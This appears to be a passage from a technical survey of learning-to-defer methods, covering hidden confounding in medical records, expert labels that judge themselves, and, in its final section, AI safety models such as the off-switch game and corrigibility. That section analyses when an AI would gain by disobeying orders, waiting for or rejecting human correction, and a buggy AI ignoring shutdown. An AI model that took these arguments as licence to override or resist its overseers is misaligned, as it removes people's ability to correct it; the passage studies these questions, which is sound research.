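| 1 | 62% | 84% | Treat nobody |
| 2 | 46.5–71.5% | 76–88% | Treat nobody |
| 3 | 41.3–74.7% | 68–89.3% | Defer (73%) |
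| 9 | 34.4–78.9% | 46.7–91.1% | Defer (73%) |

The system switches to deferral at a $\Lambda$ of about 2.4, so developers don't need the exact value. At 3, the range for treating nobody still excludes the true 60%, but the decision is right. At 2, the ranges look suitably cautious, but the system still causes 130 extra deaths. The assumed value can also be too high. In the hospital with the coin-tossing doctors, any value above 2.4 would make the system defer patients it should have kept.

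No test on the recorded data gives the right $\Lambda$. Analysts often calibrate it against recorded factors. They might leave age out of the records, see how much that changes the estimated odds of treatment, and assume that no hidden factor matters much more than age. That assumption is a judgement about the hospital, and in the example it would be wrong if severity mattered far more to doctors than anything they wrote down.

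### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

Gao and Yin (2025), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, build the marginal sensitivity model into the training of a deferral system. Written for survival, where higher is better, their objective has the form

$$\max_{\pi,\,d}\;\min_{W}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[d(x_i)\,Y_i+\big(1-d(x_i)\big)\,\pi(A_i\mid x_i)\,W_i\,Y_i\Big]$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ survived, $A_i$ is the doctor's decision, and $d(x_i)$ is the chance that the system defers the patient. If it doesn't defer, $\pi(A_i\mid x_i)$ is the chance that the model would make the same decision as the doctor. The weight $W_i$ is the number of patients that patient $i$ represents. The inner step finds the weights, within the limits set by $\Lambda$, that make the policy look worst, and the outer step picks the policy that does best under those weights.

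The deferral part of the sum is unweighted because the doctor's results are on record. Hidden confounding therefore lowers the worst-case value of the model's own decisions but not of deferring. Earlier worst-case methods could not defer. In the tests in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018), the method returned a fixed baseline of treating nobody if it could not guarantee an improvement. For the 1,000 patients here, that would be the harmful policy, whereas falling back on the doctors gives 73%.

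Weighting also makes the estimates unstable. With $\Lambda=9$, ten patients can be weighted to represent 100, so a few chance outcomes can change the policy. Ghoummaid and Shalit, in *When to Act and When to Ask* (2024), add that the weighted sum relies mainly on patients whose doctors did what the proposed policy recommends, and that Gao and Yin don't use an outcome model for the rest. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) combines worst-case estimates with outcome models, but for policies without deferral.

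### Deferring when the ranges overlap

Developers can also use the ranges directly, by having the system recommend a treatment only if the range for its effect excludes zero and defer otherwise. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) and *B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) both use this rule. Jesson and colleagues found that the range should also widen where similar patients are scarce, because hidden confounding was only one source of wrong recommendations.

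This rule ignores how good the doctor is. Ghoummaid and Shalit account for the doctor's results by giving each option a cost. The cost of treating is the highest plausible survival without treatment minus the lowest plausible survival with it. The cost of not treating is the highest plausible survival with treatment minus the lowest plausible survival without it. In their cautious version, the cost of deferring is the lowest plausible survival under the option the doctor did not choose, minus the patient's actual outcome. They train the system with Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss, using these costs in place of the reference labels that standard learning to defer requires.

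At an assumed $\Lambda$ of 2, the average costs in the example are 41.5 points for treating, −4.5 for not treating and about −11.8 for deferring. This system chooses the option with the lowest cost, so it defers, whereas the worst-case rule in the table would treat nobody. Deferring more readily protects against a $\Lambda$ that is too low, but it would also send patients to the coin-tossing doctors.

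Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that their costs lead to a decision at least as good as both the doctor's and the simple overlap rule's, provided that the ranges contain the patient's own outcome under each treatment. This condition is hard to meet for survival, because a patient's outcome is either 0 or 1 and a range from 34% to 79% contains neither. The guarantee suits outcomes such as blood pressure better, but a range for the average patient will still miss many individuals' outcomes.

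Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, object that a cost based on each patient's actual outcome is noisy. Two patients with the same record and treatment can pull the training in different directions only because one was lucky. Their method, CTLD, derives its training target from the two ranges alone, which they write as $I_0$ without treatment and $I_1$ with it:

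$$\tilde p_{\text{defer}}(x)=\frac{|I_0\cap I_1|}{|I_0\cup I_1|}$$

The target for deferral is the length of the overlap between the two outcome ranges divided by the total length they cover. In the paper's example, outcomes run from 5 to 15 without treatment and from 8 to 18 with it, so the overlap is 7, the total is 13, and the target is 0.54. The targets for not treating and treating add up to 1. They depend on the distance between the midpoints of the ranges, scaled down when the ranges are wide, and in this example they are 0.39 and 0.61. The network learns to reproduce all three targets, and the system picks the option with the highest value.

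By that rule, the system treats the patient in the example, because 0.61 is higher than 0.54. Since one of the two treatments always scores at least 0.5, the system defers only if the overlap is more than half of the total. For the 1,000 patients, even with the correct $\Lambda$ of 9, the target is 0.57 for deferral and 0.61 for withholding treatment. A system that learned this target perfectly would treat nobody and lose the 130 patients. It would start to defer only at an assumed $\Lambda$ of about 16. The target does not include the 73% survival rate that the doctors achieve, which is the best reason to defer.

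Li and colleagues can raise the deferral rate by giving the deferral part of the training loss more weight, and in their test the results stayed about as good. A network flexible enough to match the target exactly would make the same decisions whatever the weight. They also prove that lower training loss brings the system closer to the policy the target implies, but this doesn't show that the policy is good.

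### What the simulations can settle

Experiments have given conflicting results on which method copes best with a wrong $\Lambda$. Two papers tested this using Gao and Yin's simulation, where the true $\Lambda$ is about 12. Ghoummaid and Shalit found that their own method beat the simulated doctor at every assumed value, while Gao and Yin's beat the doctor only near the true value and was noticeably worse at many others. Li and colleagues report that both methods deteriorated when the assumed value was far off, and that CTLD stayed stable. The difference may come from the implementation, because the two papers trained different networks and Ghoummaid and Shalit's deferral cost has a more optimistic version. Neither claim of robustness should carry much weight until a third group repeats the comparison.

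The simulated doctor also has private information that few real doctors could match. The hidden factor is whether treatment is better for this particular patient. If half the patients with a given record are treated, treatment goes to about 92% of those it helps and about 8% of the others.

A more realistic test used records from a trial of intensive child care and home visits for premature babies with low birth weight, with one recorded characteristic hidden and the outcomes simulated. Ghoummaid and Shalit made their expert perfect whenever the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was true in 59% of cases. Their system did best when it deferred about 60% of cases, having found those where the expert was strong. But the mother's work was in the data, so the test is better evidence that a system can learn an expert's visible strengths than that it can use hidden ones. On the same kind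 of data, CTLD matched or beat nearly all the other learned methods and deferred less than a third as often as Ghoummaid and Shalit's system.

Both papers assume that after a deferral the doctor would make the same decision as the one recorded. Ghoummaid and Shalit acknowledge that a system in use might change doctors' behaviour, and that their method cannot handle a new doctor whose past decisions are not in the data. If the doctors in the example became less discerning under deferral and treated 70% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, survival would fall from 73% to 69%, slightly worse than if everyone were treated.

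### Testing whether experts know more than the records

Before a hospital worries about hidden information, it can test whether its experts have any. Alur and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, start from the hypothesis that they don't:

$$Y\perp \hat Y\mid X$$

The hypothesis is that, once the recorded features $X$ are known, the expert's prediction $\hat Y$ adds no information about the outcome $Y$. If the data contradict this, the expert could improve any algorithm that uses only $X$, including algorithms nobody has built yet.

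The test compares patients whose records match. Suppose a hospital finds 100 pairs in which exactly one patient turned out to have a serious illness and the doctor had flagged exactly one of the two. A doctor who knows nothing beyond the records would flag the right patient in about 50 pairs. If the doctor gets 65 right, the hospital can reject the hypothesis that the doctor knows nothing more, since chance would produce at least 65 only about 0.2% of the time. Real records rarely match exactly, so the test has to use close matches, and a doctor who is responding to a small difference between two records can then appear to have private information.

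Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency-room doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors' decisions appeared to reflect information that a standard risk score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate overall. An expert with extra information can therefore still be the wrong person to defer to if they make poor use of what is already in the records.

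The test also needs an outcome that the expert's decision does not affect. Among the 1,000 patients with identical records, treated patients survived less often than untreated ones, so the doctors' decisions predict survival. But the decisions would predict survival just as well if the doctors had assigned a harmful treatment by coin toss, so the test would indicate private information in either case.

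In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur and others used a weaker standard of comparison, grouping cases that no model in a chosen set can usefully tell apart, even if their records differ. Within each group, they measure how the outcome varies with the expert's answer. Suppose 60 of the 100 X-rays in a group show disease. Giving every X-ray the same answer would be right at most 60 times. A radiologist flags 50 of them, of which 40 are diseased, and correctly clears 30 of the rest, so following the radiologist gives 70 right answers. On chest X-rays, where the algorithms did better than the radiologists on average, they found that human judgement still improved predictions for a group of nearly 30% of patients, which they could identify in advance.

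For yes-or-no answers, this is close to a deferral rule. In each group, the hospital either follows the expert or gives everyone the same answer, unless the expert is wrong so often that reversing the expert's answers works better. The method needs the expert's answers and reliable outcomes, so it does not solve the treatment problem.

### Using private information beside a model

In a 2022 online experiment on house prices, Hemmer and others gave people contextual information that the AI lacked. People used it to adjust the AI's estimates, and the people and the AI together did better than either alone. The call workers in Allegheny County, who had heard the calls, also corrected many of the faulty scores. However, extra information does not guarantee that people will combine it well with a model's advice.

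Holstein and others tested in 2023 whether it helps to remind people of what the model can't see. The reminders changed how participants combined the model's output with other information, but did not necessarily improve their predictions. The effect depended on how much participants already knew about the subject. People may learn from a reminder that the model lacks something without learning how far to adjust. They may also correct for a factor that the model already accounts for.

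The risk is greater if the model learned from confounded records. In the treatment example, it would confidently advise withholding treatment from everyone. If that advice led the doctors to treat only 60% of severe cases instead of 90%, survival would fall from 73% to 68.5%, even though the doctors still made every decision.

A randomised trial could measure this without any assumption about $\Lambda$, but more patients might die. If a hospital assigned 200 patients to the naive model and 200 to the doctors, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting the 13-point difference, and would expect 26 more deaths in the model's group than in the doctors' group.

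A safer check compares doctors who treat at different rates, as in the bail studies. Suppose patients are assigned at random to two doctors, and one treats only half of the severe cases. That doctor treats 30% of all patients, while the other treats 50%. If the treatment were as harmful as it appears in the records, about 77% of the first doctor's patients should survive. But only 67% do, compared with 73% of the second doctor's. This comparison assumes that the doctors differ only in how often they treat. The hospital would also need about 900 patients per doctor to detect a 6-point gap reliably.

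## What if the expert's own answers define what counts as correct?

Archived X-rays usually come with a diagnosis, but it is often the one a radiologist wrote at the time. Leitão and colleagues say learning to defer requires an independent reference label. If the radiologist's own diagnosis is used as the label instead, the radiologist always counts as correct, so the deferral rule sends every image to the radiologist unless there is a penalty for doing so.

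With a cost $c$ for each consultation, it defers when

$$1-\max_k P(y=k\mid x)\;\geq\;c$$

When the expert's own answers are the labels, the expert always counts as correct, so the expert's strengths and weaknesses no longer affect which cases are deferred. The method becomes ordinary rejection learning with a fixed penalty, which learning to defer was supposed to improve on. $P(y=k\mid x)$ now means the chance that the radiologist would write diagnosis $k$, whether or not the patient has it. Suppose the radiologist guesses on blurred images. No classifier can predict the guesses, so on a yes-or-no question the classifier appears to be right half the time and the radiologist appears to be right every time. The system therefore sends the radiologist the blurred images, where the radiologist's reading is least useful.

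The problem is easiest to see when the label is a single past decision by the expert. It is harder to spot when the label is a majority vote that includes the expert, because the vote looks independent of any one voter. A deferral system can also generate its own labels. If the hospital stores every final diagnosis as the reference label, the classifier is counted as correct on all 800 images it kept and the radiologist on all 200 deferred ones. Recorded accuracy is then 100%, although true accuracy is 92%. A rejector trained on these records would learn to repeat the old split, because whoever answered a case is always recorded as correct.

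### When the expert is one of the voters

Suppose three radiologists answer a yes-or-no question about each image. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority answer is right on 89.6% of images, so it seems a reasonable label.

A radiologist disagrees with the vote only when both colleagues gave the other answer. This happens on 16% of images. The radiologist is wrong and the colleagues are right on 12.8% of images, and the reverse is true on 3.2%. Each radiologist therefore agrees with the vote 84% of the time. A classifier that is right on 82% of images, with errors independent of the radiologists' errors, agrees with the vote on about 75% of images. The classifier and the vote are both right on 73.5% and both wrong on 1.9%.

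Because 84% is higher than 75%, the rule defers every image to the radiologist. Over 1,000 images, the hospital pays for 1,000 readings and gets 800 right, instead of the 820 the classifier would have gotten right. To match the radiologist's 84% score, the classifier would have to be 93% accurate, which is more accurate than the vote itself.

The radiologist's advantage comes from the 32% of images on which the two colleagues disagree, because the radiologist's own vote then decides the label. The table shows how the scores change when other people supply the label.

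| Source of the label | Radiologist's score (truly 80%) | Classifier's score (truly 82%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of three, including the radiologist | 84.0% | 75.3% |
| The two colleagues, where they agree | 76.5% | 78.2% |
| Three other radiologists | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| Three other radiologists who share some errors | 87.6% | 73.6% |

Leaving out the radiologist's vote puts the classifier and the radiologist in the right order. But with only two colleagues, the hospital has to discard the one-third of images on which they disagree, which in practice would tend to be the hard ones. Three outside radiologists supply a label for every image, but their labels are sometimes wrong, which lowers both scores and shrinks the classifier's lead from 2 points to 1.6.

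The bottom row assumes that one image in ten contains an artefact that misleads every radiologist but not the classifier. Each radiologist is right on eight in nine of the other images, so their overall accuracy is still 80%. The outside panel makes the same mistakes as the radiologist on the artefact images and marks those answers correct, so the radiologist's false lead is larger than with the original vote.

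A classifier trained on such votes could learn the same mistakes and, like the human, be marked correct for them. Shared errors therefore favour whichever of the two makes them more often, which may be the classifier.

### What this means for published results

Several datasets common in deferral research have labels decided by vote. Pesenti and colleagues describe the galaxy pictures as having 30 human answers each and the offensive tweets as having three, with the majority as the reference label in both. If developers use one of those answers as the expert's, the expert is judged against a label that their own answer helped decide. If everyone answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, each person would agree with the majority of three voters 75% of the time, but with the majority of 30 only 57% of the time. The problem is therefore much more serious for the tweets than for the galaxies.

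Other benchmarks avoid this problem. CIFAR-10H keeps the original image labels, so Mozannar and Sontag could sample answers from later annotators who had not determined what counted as correct. In the FALCON tests, which included the Chaoyang colon-tissue images, Zhang and colleagues simulated the expert by replacing the reference label with a wrong answer at a chosen rate, so they set the expert's accuracy themselves, regardless of where the labels came from.

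For the tweets, the human's measured accuracy is probably too high, and so is the apparent gain from deferring. Comparisons between deferral methods are more reliable because every method is scored against the same labels, although the inflated human accuracy favors methods that defer more. People may really be better than the classifier on the deferred tweets, but we can't tell by how much from these labels.

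### Closed pipelines

*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) considers organisations that start with no labelled data. In its example, a company that wants to automate part of its hiring asks the employees who will later handle deferred applicants to label the first applicants as well. The system gives each expert a weight and combines the answers of the experts it picks into a label. It then raises the weights of the experts who matched the label and lowers the weights of those who did not.

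Suppose three quarters of the experts are biased against one group of applicants. They are right about that group only half the time and always right about the other group. The remaining experts have the opposite bias. If the system picks one expert at random for each applicant, its accuracy is 62.5% for the disadvantaged group and 87.5% for the other. Keswani and colleagues prove that training does not, on average, reduce this 25-point gap. The system uses the chosen expert's answer as the correct label, so that expert always counts as right and always gains weight.

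Their proof concerns the average over many possible runs, and a single run can turn out worse. An expert picked early becomes more likely to be picked again and to gain more weight. If one expert ends up with all the cases from the disadvantaged group, there is a three-in-four chance that this expert is biased against the group, and accuracy for the group is then 50%. Larger committees would help because the biased experts guess, so their errors partly cancel out. If they all made the same mistake, each vote would penalise the unbiased minority and the bias would grow.

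As a remedy, Keswani and colleagues propose starting with what the organisation already knows about its experts. A content moderator who writes in the dialect of a post could start with more weight on such posts. Alternatively, every expert could first answer a few carefully labelled posts. In the hiring example, if the experts unbiased towards each group started with five times the weight of the others, accuracy for the disadvantaged group would start at 81% and the gap would be 16 points. One version of the method uses this information only as a starting point, while another phases it out as cases accumulate.

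The experiment used 25,000 tweets in two dialects and 40 simulated experts, 30 of whom were better at one dialect and 10 at the other. Random committees of five were right on 66% of tweets in the worse-served dialect and 87% in the other. Accuracy was 72% and 88% when the system started with two experts known to be familiar with each dialect. (The paper reports standard English as the worse-served dialect although most of the experts were designed to be better at it, so the names are probably swapped.) Training without this information already reached about 70% on the worse-served dialect, so starting with two known experts added little. The gap between the dialects narrowed further when the system started with more of them.

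Starting with better experts improves the labels but doesn't make them independent of the experts. Training can discover a good expert whom the organisation overlooked, but the proof assumes that accurate experts hold more than half of the initial weight. If the organisation trusts the wrong people at the start, their answers become the labels, which makes them look accurate.

### Learning from experts only where they agree

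Sometimes a later outcome exists but measures the wrong thing. The Allegheny County hotline's model predicted whether a child would be removed from home, but call workers look for any child at risk, including many who need help but not removal. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* proposes using the workers' decisions as labels where the workers are consistent, and the outcome everywhere else. This method can also label reports that workers consistently dismiss, for which nobody sees an outcome.

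Each report has only one worker's decision, so the researchers have to infer whether other workers would agree. They train a model to predict the decision and select the reports for which its confidence is at least 95%. They then estimate how much each prediction would change if one worker's past cases counted slightly more. If a prediction depends heavily on one or two workers, it may reflect their habits rather than a shared view, so the method uses the outcome instead.

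In a simulated emergency department, a model trained on outcomes alone had an AUROC of 0.796 for identifying the patients who needed priority. With the combined labels it reached 0.86, even when the simulated staff wrongly dismissed 72% of one group of patients. At that error rate the staff were not consistent enough for the method to use their decisions on that group, so it ignored them. When every member of staff dismissed every woman, AUROC fell to 0.602, because the method can filter out disagreement but can't detect an error that everybody makes. The researchers suggest checking whether the combined labels change how often the model selects people from each group. In the simulation, the bias that everyone shared caused by far the largest change, but a change can also mean that the outcome was biased and the experts have corrected it.

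On 46,544 real reports, the combined labels made the model better at giving high ranks to families whose allegations a visiting social worker later substantiated and to families who were offered services. The model still predicted removals well. This is useful evidence because the visiting social worker and the call worker were different people, though both worked in the same child-welfare system and a visit happened only if a call worker had passed on the report.

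The paper also proposes a deferral version, which would hand the consistent cases to the expert and train the model on the rest. The researchers did not test it separately because they expected it to perform much like a hybrid system that imitates the experts on the consistent cases. In the emergency-department simulation with imperfect staff, the hybrid was no better than the model trained on outcomes. Deferring the consistent cases would also be a poor use of an expert's time, since a machine can already predict the expert's decisions on them.

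### When judgement is the standard

In some tasks, the expert's answer is correct by definition. This is true of a chief examiner's mark if the exam board's rules make it final, and of a policy team's decision on whether a post breaks its platform's rules. The expert's 100% accuracy is then not a measurement error, and the only argument against deferring every case is the cost of consulting the expert.

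Even so, one past answer is an imperfect record of the examiner's standard. Suppose the chief examiner would pass one kind of borderline essay on four readings out of five. Two separate readings would agree only 68% of the time, while a model that always passed such essays would agree with a new reading 80% of the time. If the standard is what the examiner usually decides, the model follows it more reliably than another reading by the examiner would. The board can find out how consistent the examiner is by asking them to mark a sample of essays again without seeing the earlier marks.

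The person who receives the deferred cases often doesn't set the standard. If ordinary markers handle them, the board can score those markers against the chief examiner without circularity. In content moderation, it may be less clear whose judgement should count. A vote among the 40 simulated moderators would let the 30 who know one dialect define what is offensive in the other. A panel of the 10 who know that other dialect might set a different standard. More data on how often the moderators agree can't show which panel is right, so the platform has to decide whose reading its policy is meant to reflect.

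### Finding a standard outside the system

When the question has a factual answer, a hospital can have the images labeled by a panel of radiologists who never receive its deferred cases. The panel should not see the answers of either the classifier or the hospital's radiologist. To compare those two on a yes-or-no question, the panel needs to read only the images on which the two disagree, since the others add equally to both scores. If their accuracies are 60% and 80% and their errors are independent, that is about 88 of the 200 hard images. The hospital's radiologist then gets no credit for agreeing with their own vote, but can still get credit for errors that the panel also makes.

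Statistical models of annotator error estimate accuracy from how often people agree. If two readers with accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$ make independent errors on a yes-or-no question, they agree with probability

$$\tfrac12\big[1+(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)\big]$$

In the voting example, any two radiologists agree on 68% of images, and each agrees with the classifier on 69.2%. If everyone does better than chance, these figures give accuracies of 80% for the radiologists and 82% for the classifier, without any reference labels. With the artefact that misleads every radiologist, two radiologists agree on 82% of images, and the same calculation gives 90% for them and 74% for the classifier. The radiologists' estimate is too high because their shared errors increase how often they agree.

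*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) combines human and AI answers using a more detailed model of errors. It groups annotators who make similar errors, such as often calling horses deer, and estimates how likely each group's members are to give each answer for each consensus label. It then trains one model per group, which takes the person's answer as an input and can correct it. When reliable labels are missing, it uses a method called Crowdlab to estimate the consensus from the annotators' own answers, so a mistake that nearly everyone makes would enter the consensus and not count as an error. Pitawela and colleagues also assume that errors depend only on the true class, which would not fit a radiologist who struggles with blurred images of every kind. They still need independent labels to assign a new person to a group and to test the system.

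Later outcomes, such as a biopsy result, can expose a mistake that every expert makes. But these outcomes arrive slowly, are often missing for one of the possible decisions, and can be poor measures of what matters. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and others of a system that used healthcare costs to measure medical need. Black patients often have lower healthcare costs than white patients with similar needs, so an algorithm that predicts cost could put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients.

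A hospital could use a panel for most comparisons and outcomes for a smaller sample, to check whether the panel shares the radiologist's errors. It should score both the radiologist and the classifier against those outcomes. Checking only the panel's accuracy would reveal little, because the artefact lowers it only from 90% to 87%. The artefact has a much larger effect on the panel's comparison, which then puts the radiologist 14 points ahead when the classifier is actually 2 points better. About 100 images with known outcomes would usually be enough to detect a discrepancy that large, but confirming the classifier's 2-point lead would take about 6,000.

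## What do expert errors mean for AI systems designed to defer to humans for safety?

Some proposals for AI safety have an AI system ask a person, or obey one, when it is unsure what to do. They judge the AI's actions by what the person wants, but the person can mistakenly decide against their own wishes, for example by approving a command without reading it. A safety guarantee that relies on asking can therefore fail when the person decides wrongly. Developers set the rule for when a hospital classifier defers, but in several of these proposals the AI itself weighs whether to accept a correction, so it may have a reason to reject one if it expects the person to err.

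### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice with one AI, one human and one proposed action. The AI tries to maximise the action's value to the human but is uncertain what that value is. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the AI off. If the human always chooses correctly, they stop the action only when it is harmful, so waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the action could turn out good or bad.

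Real people make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong choice at rate $e$. Waiting is then worth

$$p(1-e)-(1-p)e=p-e$$

while acting at once is worth $2p-1$. If $p$ is at least one half, the AI gains by waiting only if $e<1-p$.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 20% of the time | Waiting pays if the human errs less than |
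|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1% |

An AI that always acts is wrong with probability $1-p$, so this is the same as Mozannar and Sontag's rule to defer when the human is more likely to be right. The more confident the AI is, the less human error it can tolerate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI with no uncertainty should defer only to a perfectly rational human. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

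An AI can tolerate more human error when a bad action would do much more harm than a good one would do good. If the harm were 50 times the good, a 99% confident AI would gain by waiting for a human who erred up to about a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that people err less when more is at stake, but the experiments on automation bias and fatigue give little reason to expect this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the AI's choice for any pattern of human error.

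Designers could make the AI less confident so that it waits more often, but too little confidence lowers the expected payoff, as does too much. If an AI's actions are good 90% of the time but it assumes 70%, it will wait for the human who errs 20% of the time and get an expected payoff of 0.70, when acting at once would give 0.80. If the true figure is 70% and the AI assumes 90%, it will act at once and get 0.40, when waiting would give 0.50.

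The AI also needs an estimate of $e$, the human's error rate, and offline accuracy can mislead it just as it misleads a rejector. Suppose the human errs on 5% of past cases but on 20% of the requests the AI sends. An AI that is 90% confident in its action will wait for the human because it expects a payoff of 0.85, but the payoff will average 0.70. If the AI then learns the true error rate, it will stop waiting. This improves its decisions if its confidence is justified, but otherwise it removes the only check on them.

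### When obedience costs value

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study an AI that receives a long series of orders. It can obey each one, or it can use all the orders so far to infer the human's preferences and do what best satisfies them. They prove that obeying every order is the best policy only if the human never errs. Otherwise, the AI can learn to recognise mistaken orders. The more often the human errs, the more the AI can eventually gain by disobeying, though it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of the human's preferences.

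This result assumes that the AI has the right model of the human. Someone who has ordered coffee 50 times and now orders tea may have pressed the wrong button or may have a sore throat. An AI whose model does not account for sore throats will bring coffee. In simulations, an AI that lacked some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if it had obeyed every order. An AI with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than if it had always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, and to favour obedience while models of people remain poor.

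A wrong estimate of how often the human errs can do less damage. If the AI picks the preferences that make the observed orders most probable, a wrong error rate scales all its estimates by the same factor, and its choices stay the same. The theoretically optimal method, which also uses prior beliefs, lacks this protection. Even the robust method assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A human with automation bias errs towards what the machine suggested, so the AI could mistake its own suggestion for the human's preference.

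Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. The AI obeys roughly the first ten orders and estimates the human's preferences from each order alone. These estimates should nearly always favour the orders they came from. If they often don't, its model is probably missing something, and the AI should keep obeying.

### When the AI's own model is faulty

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that this check would miss. If the AI's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, the AI will appear to predict every order perfectly and will pass the check, but it may then carry out the bad action every time.

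Carey's main example is a programming error. A risky action gains 2 in half of all cases and loses 50 in the rest, while a safe action always gains 1. Only the human knows which case applies. One AI in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. It takes the risky action whatever the human orders, and it ignores an order to shut down for the same reason. The error leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average, which is more than the maximum possible gain of 2. The faulty AI is uncertain about what the human wants, as proposed in work on the off-switch game, but the sign is wrong in every possibility it considers.

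If developers hard-code the AI to obey the shutdown order, the human can order the safe action first and shut the AI down if it disobeys. This strategy yields 1 with a working AI and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that the button does not depend on the rest of the system being error-free.

An AI that must always obey a human passes on all of the human's mistakes, but requiring obedience can still protect against faulty AIs. In the simple off-switch case, an AI that is justifiably 90% confident in its action gets an average payoff of 0.70 if it waits for a human who errs 20% of the time, and 0.80 if it acts without waiting. If a faulty AI proposes only harmful actions, waiting for the same human cuts the average loss from 1 to 0.20. Making every AI wait therefore gives a better average result if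 more than about 11% are faulty, or more than about 1.2% if a faulty AI's actions do ten times the harm.

### When the human and the AI see different things

An AI can be wrong to defer to a human even when the human reasons perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that has code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

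| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system (1.0) | +3 | −5 |
| New system (2.0) | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human does best by allowing the code only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the AI runs old code immediately and waits only when the code is new. That policy is worth 1.75, although it occasionally runs old code on a new system.

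Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is an optimal policy if the human knows everything the AI knows. An AI that could tell the human which code it had could therefore always wait, and the pair would get 2. But giving the human only some of the missing information can mean that the human gets to decide less often. In a variant with three system versions, the AI waits with both kinds of code when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the full number, the best policy is to wait with only one kind, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

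A hospital or software company therefore cannot assume that an AI will defer more when its overseers are better informed. Garber and colleagues' model covers a single decision, attaches no penalty to seeking human feedback and assumes a rational human. They leave open how often their examples arise in practice. Full reporting by the AI would also help less with real people than in the model, because people may anchor on the report.

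### Matching a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove guarantees for an AI that asks a mentor to choose some of its actions. The agent keeps a large set of possible models of the world, each with a probability. It takes the most probable ones until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total, say 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst case among them:

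$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected reward of plan $\pi$ if world-model $\nu$ is true. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The agent also asks when every plan has a worst case of zero.

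Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. It can earn more if, for example, the mentor tosses a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, because the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. They also prove that the chance of asking the mentor falls towards zero. The agent asks only while it is plausible that the mentor would do much better, and experience gradually rules that out.

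Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. The agent's set includes a model that matches the real world until a given event occurs and then pays no reward ever again. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep that model in its worst case, it will avoid causing the event or ask the mentor. The probability that it never causes the event for the first time on its own is at least

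$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true world-model and $c_E$ is the probability of the catastrophe version relative to it. With $w(\mu)=1\%$ and $c_E=0.1$, 95% pessimism guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee needs 99.999% pessimism. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor choose all the early actions would raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

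A careless mentor weakens both guarantees. An agent can earn as much as a careless mentor and still perform poorly. If the mentor deletes a company's backups once, the deletion has a precedent, so the safety theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. The agent may still avoid it if the deletion lowered rewards, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The theory allows for some change in the mentor, because the mentor's policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. It covers a mentor who gets worse after every hundred requests, if the agent's set of mentor-models includes that pattern, but not a replacement mentor whose behaviour none of the models describes. Even where the proof holds, it sets no limit on how long the agent takes to adjust to a change, and an agent that seldom asks gets little evidence that the mentor has changed. The agent is also judged against the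 mentor's current performance, so if the mentor gets out of practice because the agent rarely asks, matching the mentor becomes easier and less useful.

The proof also assumes that the mentor has no private information and chooses based only on the history that the agent also sees. A doctor who acts on severity noticed at the bedside violates this assumption, and the agent could learn that a useful treatment is harmful. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for complex environments, so nobody has tested the full design with a human mentor.

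### How often people catch a dangerous request

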